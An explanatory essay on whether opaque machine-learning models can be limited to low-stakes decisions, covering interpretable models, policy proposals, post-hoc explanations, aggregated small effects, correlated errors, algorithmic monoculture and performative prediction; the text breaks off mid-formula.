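# Whether black-box AI models can be restricted to trivial decisions

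## What a black-box model is and what it would mean to keep it for trivial decisions

A black-box model is a computer model whose workings people cannot follow, because the calculation is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Banks, hospitals, courts and websites use such models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a visitor will click on an advertisement. Since about 2017, some researchers, legislators and judges have tried to keep black boxes out of the decisions that most affect people's lives, which would limit their use to decisions where little is at stake.

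Restricting black-box models to trivial decisions requires knowing in advance which decisions are trivial, which can be hard. For example, which post a social media user sees first makes almost no difference to anybody, but a large platform makes that choice billions of times a day, for a good part of a country's population.

### Interpretable models and black boxes

The opposite of a black box is an interpretable model, built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) give the example of 2HELPS2B, an intensive-care score that estimates how likely a patient is to have a seizure soon. It has six items, most of them patterns in a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Five items count one point each, and the sixth, brief rhythmic discharges, counts two. A patient who has had a seizure before and shows brief rhythmic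 discharges therefore scores three, which a table converts to a 50% risk. Zero points means less than 5%, and six or more means 95.3%. The table follows the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)), where s is the number of points. A doctor can do the sum on paper, see which item contributed most to the result, and notice if the score leaves out something she knows about the patient.

An algorithm chose the items and the points by searching for the values that best fit the records of past patients. Every point value had to be a whole number between −10 and 10, and only a few items could have a value other than zero. These restrictions make the score readable, but they also make the search much harder than fitting a model without them.

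A deep neural network takes its inputs as a list of numbers, x, multiplies them by a table of weights, W, adds another set of numbers, b, and passes each result through a simple function, g, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This computation, h = g(Wx + b), is one layer. Its output becomes the input to the next layer, which has its own weights, and after the last layer a weighted sum gives the prediction. Training sets the weights. Rudin and Carlson put their number in modern networks in the millions, and the largest networks now have far more. Each step is easy arithmetic, but no weight in the middle of the network corresponds to anything like "prior seizure, one point", because a number in a late layer depends on all the inputs through all the layers before it.

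In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg gives two reasons a model can be hard to understand. A model with very many inputs is hard to grasp even when its formula is simple. Deep learning is obscure at a more basic level, she argues, because no closed equation, decision tree or graph can represent what the model does. Taken literally, the second claim goes too far, since the network just described is an equation, but writing the equation out does not help anyone see why one applicant gets a loan and a similar one does not.

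Interpretability also comes in degrees. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that no single definition of it suits every purpose. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a spectrum, from models whose variables a person can consider all together to models with one light constraint, such as a rule that the estimate must rise whenever a particular input rises. Some neural networks are interpretable. One that Rudin describes classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of earlier photographs and adding up the similarities, so the comparisons it displays are the calculation itself. Many researchers also use the word "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box's outputs, but such a model does not make the black box itself any more interpretable.

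Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that outsiders could probably understand it if the owner published it. Outsiders can see which variables a complicated public model uses and analyze its parts, but they may not even be able to run a test case through a secret model, however simple it is. Publishing a model would end the secrecy without making the model less complicated. An owner who wants to keep a formula secret also has a reason to make it longer, because rivals could easily reconstruct a very short one.

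### How a recommender system ranks items

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a person is shown, such as posts, videos or products. A typical one first gathers hundreds or thousands of candidate items. A model, often a deep network, then predicts how likely the user is to react to each item in several ways, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching to the end. These reactions, when measured, are called engagement. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results for each item, and sorts the items by their totals. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like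 it. The user's reactions then become data for the next round of training. A recommender system can be a black box in both senses, with a network too complicated to follow and weights that the company does not publish.

### The proposal in its main versions

The earliest well-known version of this proposal concerns public bodies. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) recommends that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, stop using black-box AI and algorithmic systems, whether they come from outside vendors or are built in-house. The report calls these domains "high stakes" and bases the recommendation on due process, the right to fair treatment in official proceedings. In its announcement, the AI Now Institute (2017), a research centre at New York University, called for "an end" to such systems in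 core public institutions. The recommendation itself is softer, adding that the systems should at a minimum be open to public auditing, testing and review.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government* describes black boxes as systems opaque to outside scrutiny. In it, the institute's co-founder Kate Crawford adds that an agency can disclose how a system performs without disclosing its code. A deep network that nobody can follow would therefore seem to meet the minimum requirement if any outsider may test it.

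*AI in the UK*, a report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords (April 2018), drew the line by a system's effect on a person. Many witnesses raised the idea of restricting unintelligible systems in important or safety-critical areas, and named courts, healthcare, personal loans and insurance, self-driving vehicles and weapons. The law professor Chris Reed drew the line differently. He thought people could accept a system that no one can explain in advance if it greatly benefits society and money can compensate for any loss, but not if it puts fundamental rights at risk.

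The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reproduces the committee's rule in full. The committee considers it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a "substantial impact on an individual's life" unless the system can generate a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until other solutions are found. In certain safety-critical settings, the committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent kinds of AI, even if these were less accurate. The Lords would therefore allow a black box to be used for important decisions if it came with a good enough explanation, but Rudin would not. The Government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development.

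In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution, ruled on a new data protection law that allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, including decisions with legal or other significant effects on a person. Its challengers objected that some algorithms revise their own rules, so the authority itself would not know which rules it had applied. The Council upheld the law on conditions. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, tell the person the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot do so without disclosing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal, and the authority must then review the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. The processing may not use sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

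The Council also held that whoever is responsible for the processing must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and validation. This does not rule out all machine learning. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, although the responsible body would still have to explain it in detail, which could be hard. An official may also consult a self-revising system and then make the decision personally.

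Rudin's version has a different condition. She asks policymakers to consider barring black boxes from some high-stakes uses where an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on sellers, who could offer a black box only where no transparent alternative exists. She has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task, so that buyers could see what they gain by accepting the opacity. Rudin deliberately limits her proposal to high-stakes uses and warns that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

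Each of these four texts identifies an area where black boxes are unacceptable, or acceptable only under certain conditions. None lists decisions for which they are fine. AI Now defines its area by institution, so it includes minor decisions inside a welfare office but excludes private companies of any size. The other three define theirs by how a decision affects the person it concerns.

### What counts as low stakes

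Rudin and Carlson are the best source on which decisions black-box models could be kept for. Their test is that in low-stakes decisions, "mistakes don't cause irreparable harm, and can be made regularly ..." Their examples are handwriting recognition, the classification of images on the internet, and online advertising, and they say machine learning developed essentially around problems of this sort. In high-stakes decisions, even a single error may be unacceptable, as when a court releases a dangerous man on bail or a bank denies a reliable applicant a mortgage.

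The test is how bad a single mistake would be. A person who sees an advertisement for the wrong shoes loses nothing, so advertising passes. Read generously, the phrase "without large repercussions" could cover the combined effect of many mistakes, but Rudin and Carlson put advertising on the list without estimating that effect. The test also leaves out effects that don't come from mistakes. A recommender system that predicts every click correctly makes no mistakes by its own measure, but it may still change what millions of people read.

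The individual stakes of a decision are how much it can help or harm the person it concerns. The total stakes of a system are the combined effect of all its decisions on everyone it reaches, over time. Suppose a feed has 100 million users, all eligible to vote, and a change in its ordering lowers each user's chance of voting by a tenth of a percentage point. No user would notice, and no complaint about a single post would have any substance, but the expected loss is 100,000 votes. A machine that misreads one postal address in a thousand also makes many errors, but each one delays a letter, and the effects of those delays do not all go in the same direction.

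A decision can also have high individual stakes but modest total stakes, as with a seizure score used in one small hospital. For the purposes of the proposal, a decision is trivial only if both are small. Most statements of the proposal address only the individual stakes, which is why recommender systems tend to be permitted without much discussion.

Restricting black-box models to trivial decisions depends on two premises. The first is that people can do without knowing how a model reached its output if its errors do little harm and someone can correct them. The second is that someone can tell how high the stakes are by the time a company, agency or regulator has to decide whether the model may be used.

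The second premise is harder to satisfy, partly because the model is opaque. Rudin and Carlson ask how anyone can know that a complex black box will behave as expected outside the controlled setting where its makers trained it. The stakes can also change while the product stays the same. Rudin recounts that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. On most days an air-quality reading on a search page matters little, but during a fire someone with asthma may use it to decide whether to go outside.

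## The arguments for and against confining black-box models to low stakes

Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations of a black box's outputs are unreliable, and much of her case for interpretable models starts from this claim. If such explanations were reliable, there would be little reason to restrict black boxes to trivial decisions. A bank, for example, could use any model it liked and send each rejected applicant the reason.

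### Explanations that misstate the model

Most such explanations come from a second model that imitates the black box. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. Any such explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell which group their case falls into.

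A model that imitates a black box can match its outputs without using the same variables. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal record alone. In the American data that Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race, so a second model that uses race could match many of the predictions and wrongly "explain" a high score by the defendant's race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal record, but its formula is secret.

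For images, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that most affected the output. Rudin prints two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look nearly identical. They show an engineer which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin's objection is strongest where someone relies on the explanation of a single decision, and weaker where engineers only want to find faults. Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for reading X-rays had picked up the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin accepts that even an added explanation would have exposed this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* goes further, arguing that approximate explanations can make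 clinicians and AI more accurate as a team.

Experiments so far give that hope limited support. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman reviews them in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). Showing people which inputs had counted most, or what change would have reversed the output, did little or nothing to improve their use of the system. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the output easier to check for one particular task did reduce over-reliance.

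### Errors in the inputs

A complicated model also gives people more chances to enter data incorrectly. People enter the data for COMPAS through a survey. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three entries, it would be about 3%. Rudin refers to people wrongly denied parole and to typing errors in COMPAS that decided whether a defendant got bail. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer on the form still cannot show how much it changed the score, because the calculation is secret.

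COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. Those who do know can't work out how far to adjust the score, because they can't see how it was calculated.

Rudin's reasons all concern harm to one identifiable person. In a film recommender, the same typing error would only produce a bad suggestion. Her reasons therefore support limiting black-box models according to how much a single error can harm someone, but they are little help in deciding whether to restrict a system whose individual errors are harmless but whose total stakes are large.

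### Whether interpretable models are as accurate

A hospital might accept bad explanations and hard-to-spot errors if a black-box model saved more patients than an interpretable one. Rudin replies that black-box models usually have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful variables, such as age, income or number of past offences.

Her best-known example is a list of three rules that performs about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, with similar rates of correct and false alarms. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can see that the first rule uses sex and object to it.

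An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are an enormous number of possible lists, but CORELS can rule out most of them without testing them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

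Interpretable models also predicted default as well as black boxes did in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one of the interpretable models won a prize. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

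Rudin also argues that simple, accurate models should be common. She defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest that any method achieves. This set may be very large, because real datasets are finite and often cannot show which of several good models is best. If its members also differ a good deal in their individual predictions, some of them are probably close to a simple function, which is then in the set too.

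Rudin acknowledges that this is a conjecture about what large sets tend to contain. The evidence is that very different methods, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees), often perform equally well on the same table of data.

Simple interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes on images and sound, so the argument for confining black boxes to low stakes loses its main support there. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model has to construct useful features from thousands of them, and no short formula over pixels comes near the best result. Rudin's answer is a bird-recognising network that compares parts of photographs and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A person can see which birds' throats the network matched, but the measure of similarity it learned remains hard to follow. Rudin offers no interpretable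 equivalent for models that translate or write text.

Whether a model's power and explainability conflict is still unresolved. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, takes it as widely acknowledged that they do. Buijsman (2026) finds no clear inverse relation in experiments, but the four studies he cites date from 2020 to 2022 and are too old to establish how newer models compare. For tabular data, it seems fair to make the seller of a black box show that an interpretable model does worse. For images and language, a ban would probably reduce accuracy.

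Recommender systems use purchase histories as well as pictures, video and text. In Duke Engineering's *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin uses them to illustrate why a company would want a black box, because very many factors may affect whether to suggest a pair of rain boots, and secrecy protects the method from competitors. She objects to using the same methods for high-stakes decisions. Since she counts product recommendations as low stakes, her proposal would not require anyone to check whether an interpretable ranking model would work as well.

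### The case for using black boxes

Some scientists and engineers defend black boxes by comparing expected gains with expected losses. If a model is right with probability p, it is worth using when p × (value of a right answer) is greater than (1 − p) × (loss from a wrong one). Suppose an advertisement works once in a hundred times and earns the seller a dollar when it does, while an unwanted one costs a tenth of a cent. The expected gain is one cent and the expected loss about a tenth of a cent, so the seller should use the model even without knowing why it chose a particular customer.

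The sum is correct, but it includes only the seller's costs. Like Rudin and Carlson's test of low stakes, it also leaves out harm from correct predictions. For example, a model that shows an advertisement for a high-interest loan to the people most likely to take it has predicted correctly, even if the loan harms them.

The same defenders would also allow a black box in high-stakes decisions if it gives the best results available, as some systems do when they help radiologists find cancers. Rudin could agree, if someone had tried an interpretable model first. There is little dispute about using black boxes in research. In one study that did not affect any patient's treatment, a network trained on images of the retina could distinguish men's eyes from women's. No one had noticed this difference before, and scientists then went looking for the cause.

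The best-known argument from medicine comes from the philosopher Alex John London, and Buijsman sets it out before replying to it. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. People also explain their own decisions poorly, so London argues that it is unreasonable to demand more of a machine, and that what matters is how often it is right. Plausible explanations can also do harm when they are false. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory held that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials refuted the theory. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means missing diagnoses.

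Some writers call choosing an interpretable medical system over a more accurate black box a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer the interpretable system, and that designers have reason to take this into account because an accurate system does not help patients if doctors ignore it.

Buijsman's own reply is stronger, because it accepts that only results matter. In most important settings a person makes the final decision, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the system's. He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, mostly because they kept their first answer in 72%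 of the cases where the system disagreed with them.

People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task, clicked less and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

These results count against London's conclusion, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that an opaque system can't be faulted on outcomes if it still leads to better decisions. He would keep opaque AI in supporting roles, where the person can give reasons for the decision without referring to the system. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation. Both draw the line by the system's role, which is often easier to establish beforehand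 than its stakes.

London's comparison with human beings has another weakness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, notes that lending, hiring and admissions are rarely left to one person's judgement. Organisations have rules, written reasons and appeals for these decisions. The chapter quotes Strandburg's explanation that institutions demand reasons because human beings are inscrutable and prone to error. On this view, people being black boxes is a reason to keep such safeguards when a machine takes over.

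Robbins objects to how the debate is framed, arguing that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. A move in the board game Go needs no explanation, and neither does a bank's fraud alert, since the customer can confirm the payment and unlock the card. Refusing a loan does need one, he argues, so opaque models should not decide loan applications.

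He then argues that explainable machine learning is pointless even there. To check an explanation, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. If a lender knows that savings and debts are acceptable and height is not, a programmer can write the acceptable ones into a program that uses no machine learning.

But a person can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that debt matters but not know whether it matters twice as much as income. An algorithm can find such weights, as one did for the seizure score 2HELPS2B, and a doctor can read them. Robbins's dilemma therefore applies to opaque machine learning but not to interpretable machine learning.

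His examples also show how easy it is to underestimate the stakes. One is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identifies 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins writes that it cannot cause harm, since a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. In a footnote he reports a colleague's worry that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program signals one. The worry seems realistic, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters put in less effort when the system was better.

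### Whether opacity hides the stakes

Robbins admits that it would be extremely difficult to establish that an algorithm carries no risk, and he asks how anyone would know that a loan had been wrongly refused. One could then argue that the proposal is circular. A company may use a black box only if the use is trivial, which depends on what the model does in that use. But nobody can see what the model does, because it is a black box. The company would therefore have to make the model transparent to show that it doesn't need to be.

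This is plainly wrong for some uses, because the setting limits the harm whatever the model does. If a program can only choose moves in a game of Go, the worst it can do is lose the game.

For other uses, people can measure a model's effects without knowing how it works, as they do with drugs. Krishnan (2020), as reported by Buijsman, argues that an auditor can detect discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without looking inside the model. Robbins describes a program that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists but performs poorly on dark skin. An auditor could discover that faster by comparing its error rates for light and dark skin than by reading its weights. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions in general by their outcomes, on the ground that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

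Making a model interpretable would not reveal its total stakes. Even if a platform published a three-line ranking formula, readers would not know how 100 million people would respond to the resulting feed, because that depends on the users as much as on the formula.

So the proposal is not strictly circular, but measurement has its own limits. Somebody has to choose what to measure, and an average over all patients would have hidden the problem in those with dark skin. Small effects also need very large samples. An experiment to detect the feed change that lowers each user's chance of voting by a tenth of a percentage point would need roughly four million people in each of two groups. This assumes that about half of users vote and that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A large platform could run it, but a regulator or university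 could not without the platform's cooperation.

The more serious difficulty is that the proposal requires someone to judge the stakes before anyone uses the model, when the best evidence about them usually comes from its use. With an interpretable model, people can at least find some faults beforehand by reading it, such as a rule that depends on sex.

### What people want when little is at stake

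Rudin and Robbins both assume that there is little need to understand low-stakes decisions. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019), a survey experiment by two IBM researchers, gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers wrote short descriptions of decisions involving AI and varied seven features, each with two versions, to make 128 scenarios. One feature was the stakes, which were low for a meal plan and high for a prison sentence. Other features included whether a human or the AI decided, and whether a person could examine the model and understand its reasons.

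The researchers recruited 362 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 320 who passed an attention check. Each person rated one scenario of each kind, on scales from 1 to 4. Interpretable models averaged 2.4 for trustworthiness and black boxes 2.1. Meal plans scored 2.4 and prison sentences 2.0. The preference for interpretable models did not differ significantly between the two decisions, so the researchers extended Rudin's advice to low stakes.

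The data do not fully support that conclusion. Finding no significant difference does not show that the preference is equally strong in both cases, and a single meal-planning scenario cannot represent all low-stakes decisions. Participants rated the stress of a bad meal plan 3.7 out of 7, so they may not have thought it trivial. Above all, no one had to choose between an interpretable model and one that was cheaper or more accurate, a choice that a company with a recommender system might face. A description of how the model had been trained and tested raised trust slightly more than interpretability did, from 2.0 to 2.4, and a company can publish such a description without simplifying the model.

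## How many small decisions add up: formal models

A system's decisions can have large total stakes even when nobody would care about any single one. Small effects can add up, errors can fall in the same direction, a model's outputs can change the data it later learns from, and one minor fault can lead to another. The mathematics of each process is fairly simple, but the results depend on assumptions that may not hold for a real feed.

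### Addition

Suppose a feed makes 1,000 ranking choices for each voter before an election, and each choice makes the voter 0.0001 percentage points more likely to vote for one of two candidates. That is one chance in a million, which neither the voter nor anyone else could notice. After all 1,000 choices, the voter is 0.1 percentage points more likely to pick that candidate. With 10 million voters, the expected gain is

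1,000 × 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 votes.

The feed has made 10 billion choices, and every one of them would pass a test of triviality that looked at it alone.

This sum assumes that every choice helps the same candidate. If each choice were equally likely to help either candidate, independently of the others, the effects would almost cancel, and all 10 billion choices together would typically shift the expected result by about a tenth of a vote.

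The sum also assumes that the effects last. If the feed makes one such choice a day and a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off daily, the total never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 times the effect of one choice, or 100 votes. Choices with the same individual effect can therefore add up to 10,000 votes, 100 or practically none, and nobody can tell which by studying a single choice.

The economist Alfred Kahn described this kind of accumulation in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1966). Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train ran in all weathers but was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, plane or bus when they could. In May 1959 the railway closed the line for lack of revenue, to the dismay of its commuters. The railway had to decide whether to keep the whole line, a choice no traveller had faced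 when deciding about a single trip. Kahn argued that if 100 customers each choose x and the market responds with X = 100x, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for X.

Kahn's point applies to a feed that learns from clicks. Someone who clicks on a quarrel has chosen only to read that quarrel, but retraining on many such clicks may fill the feed with quarrels. Engagement data can't show whether users would have agreed to that result.

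In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that it is a mistake to ignore effects because they are small. He imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million or less. If each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a country with many reactors will soon have run that risk a million times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then is about 63%.

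Effects that nobody can notice are harder to deal with. In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but after a thousand presses all of them are in severe pain. Parfit concludes that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Otherwise no press would make anyone's pain worse, and the victims' severe pain at the end would be no worse than their pain at the start. He argues that even someone who rejects this conclusion must accept that acts with imperceptible effects can be wrong, because together they do great harm.

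Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his claim that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do as a group. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, discusses the same problem using the examples of plastic bags and car journeys, which do negligible harm individually but real harm in the millions.

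Much of this dispute is about how to blame one person for a small part of what a crowd does. The dispute matters less for a platform, because one company sets the rule behind all the choices. A platform is more like another of Parfit's cases, in which each torturer has a single victim and turns the switch a thousand times himself, and nobody would excuse him on the grounds that no single turn hurt.

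Parfit also explains why people tend to make this mistake. In a small community, if nobody has grounds for complaint, probably nobody has been harmed. A test of individual stakes relies on the same inference, which fails when one rule affects millions of people slightly.

### Correlated errors

In the election example, everything depended on whether the effects pointed the same way. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose a system makes N decisions whose errors average zero. Each error has a standard deviation (SD, the usual distance from the average) of σ, and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The variance of the total error, which is the square of its SD, is then

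Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Each decision adds its own variance, σ², plus ρσ² for each of the N − 1 other decisions. There are far more pairs of decisions than single decisions, so the pairs can account for most of the total variance even if ρ is tiny.

If a million decisions each have an error with standard deviation σ = 1, and the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), most of the errors cancel and the total error has a standard deviation of 1,000. If the correlation between any two errors is instead ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about 100,000. A correlation that weak would be hard to notice in any two decisions, but it makes the million errors average out no better than about 100 independent ones would.

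The expected total stays at zero when errors are correlated. Correlation therefore matters little if errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it matters a great deal if harm begins once the total passes a threshold. Suppose each error moves an election count by about one vote either way, and the leading candidate is 50,000 votes ahead. Independent errors would almost never change the winner, but errors with a correlation of ρ = 0.01 would change the winner about 31% of the time, if the total follows a bell curve.

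Errors are likely to be correlated when one model makes all the decisions. During the California wildfires, for example, BreezoMeter's air-quality readings were too favourable for many people at once. A test can easily miss this correlation. A company that checks 10,000 decisions on one ordinary day gets a good estimate of the size of individual errors, but it observes the conditions those decisions share, such as clear air, only once.

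Being able to inspect how a model works helps more when its errors are correlated than when separate errors simply add up, because a single fault found beforehand may affect every case.

### One model in many institutions

Correlation also arises when separate institutions use the same model. Creel and Hellman (2022) call such models "algorithmic leviathans", and Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the objection that these models shut the same people out everywhere. A job applicant rejected by one employer can normally hope that the next will judge differently. The writer Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who received one rejection after another. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had seemingly detected his mental health condition.

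Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left out whether or not the firms use the same ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way, because two of the six possible shared rankings leave her out, as do 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings. Under a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by the other, because once the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up is the second firm's first choice.

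The reply assumes a fixed number of places, but banks may lend to everyone who scores above a cutoff. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000, but if they share a model, all five refuse one in ten. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed with separate algorithms if the cutoffs are fixed. They see no reason to expect this in hiring, since employing more people would require more jobs.

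A feed is like hiring for the people who post, because readers have limited time and each post shown takes a place from another. It is more like lending for the readers, because there is no fixed number of people a feed can mislead.

A shared model can also make decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

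In an invented example, two firms hire in turn from three applicants, only one of whom is good. A recruiter ranks the applicants correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order, while an algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and otherwise randomly. One of the firms hires the good candidate 91.7% of the time if each uses its own recruiter, but 90% of the time if both use the algorithm. Two recruiters do better because the second can spot a good candidate the first one missed, whereas the second firm to use the algorithm just takes the next person on the same ranking.

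Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, buying raises the firm's chance of hiring the good candidate from 45.8% to 54.2%. If its rival already has the algorithm, buying raises that chance from 40.8% to 45%. Both firms therefore buy, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

The general theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking must still be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. A firm must also do better on average when the firm hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off in total. Not every shared algorithm has this effect. In the invented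 case, the firms would do better sharing an algorithm that was right more than 75% of the time than using the two recruiters.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss of overall welfare from shared algorithms in one kind of hiring market, and concludes that they do not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss is in other models.

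Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm could combine the judgements of many algorithms and do at least as well as they do separately, although it is unclear whether this is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find when one ranking determines all the outcomes. Regulators, for example, could audit one widely used model more easily than 50 different ones.

### Feedback

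The discussion so far has assumed that a model doesn't change the people it affects. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper's other example is recommendations, which shape people's preferences and so what they consume.

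In the standard theory of machine learning, a model with parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, is judged on a fixed population of data, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the population that results from using the model. The error that matters is then

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ),

which they call the performative risk. A test before release can only use data from before release. It therefore measures the model's error on a population that will no longer exist once the model is in use.

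One of their examples, a biased coin, is easy to adapt to a feed. Suppose that without the feed's influence, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would watch a political video. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. Because the feed acts on these predictions, the true probability rises by 0.2θ for group A and falls by 0.2θ for group B. Before release, the best value of θ is 0.2, and the predictions are exactly right when tested. After release, 74% of group A watches instead of 70%. The company retrains the model and gets θ = 0.24, which raises the figure to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, θ settles at 0.25, and 75% of group A and 25% of group B watch. The predictions are again exactly right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 50.

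Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. A different model, with θ of about 0.33, has the lowest error. That value of θ exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes them to about 77% and 23%, where their behaviour is easier to predict. A company that only wanted accurate predictions would therefore have a reason to make its users more predictable.

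Retraining is certain to settle down if

ε < γ/β.

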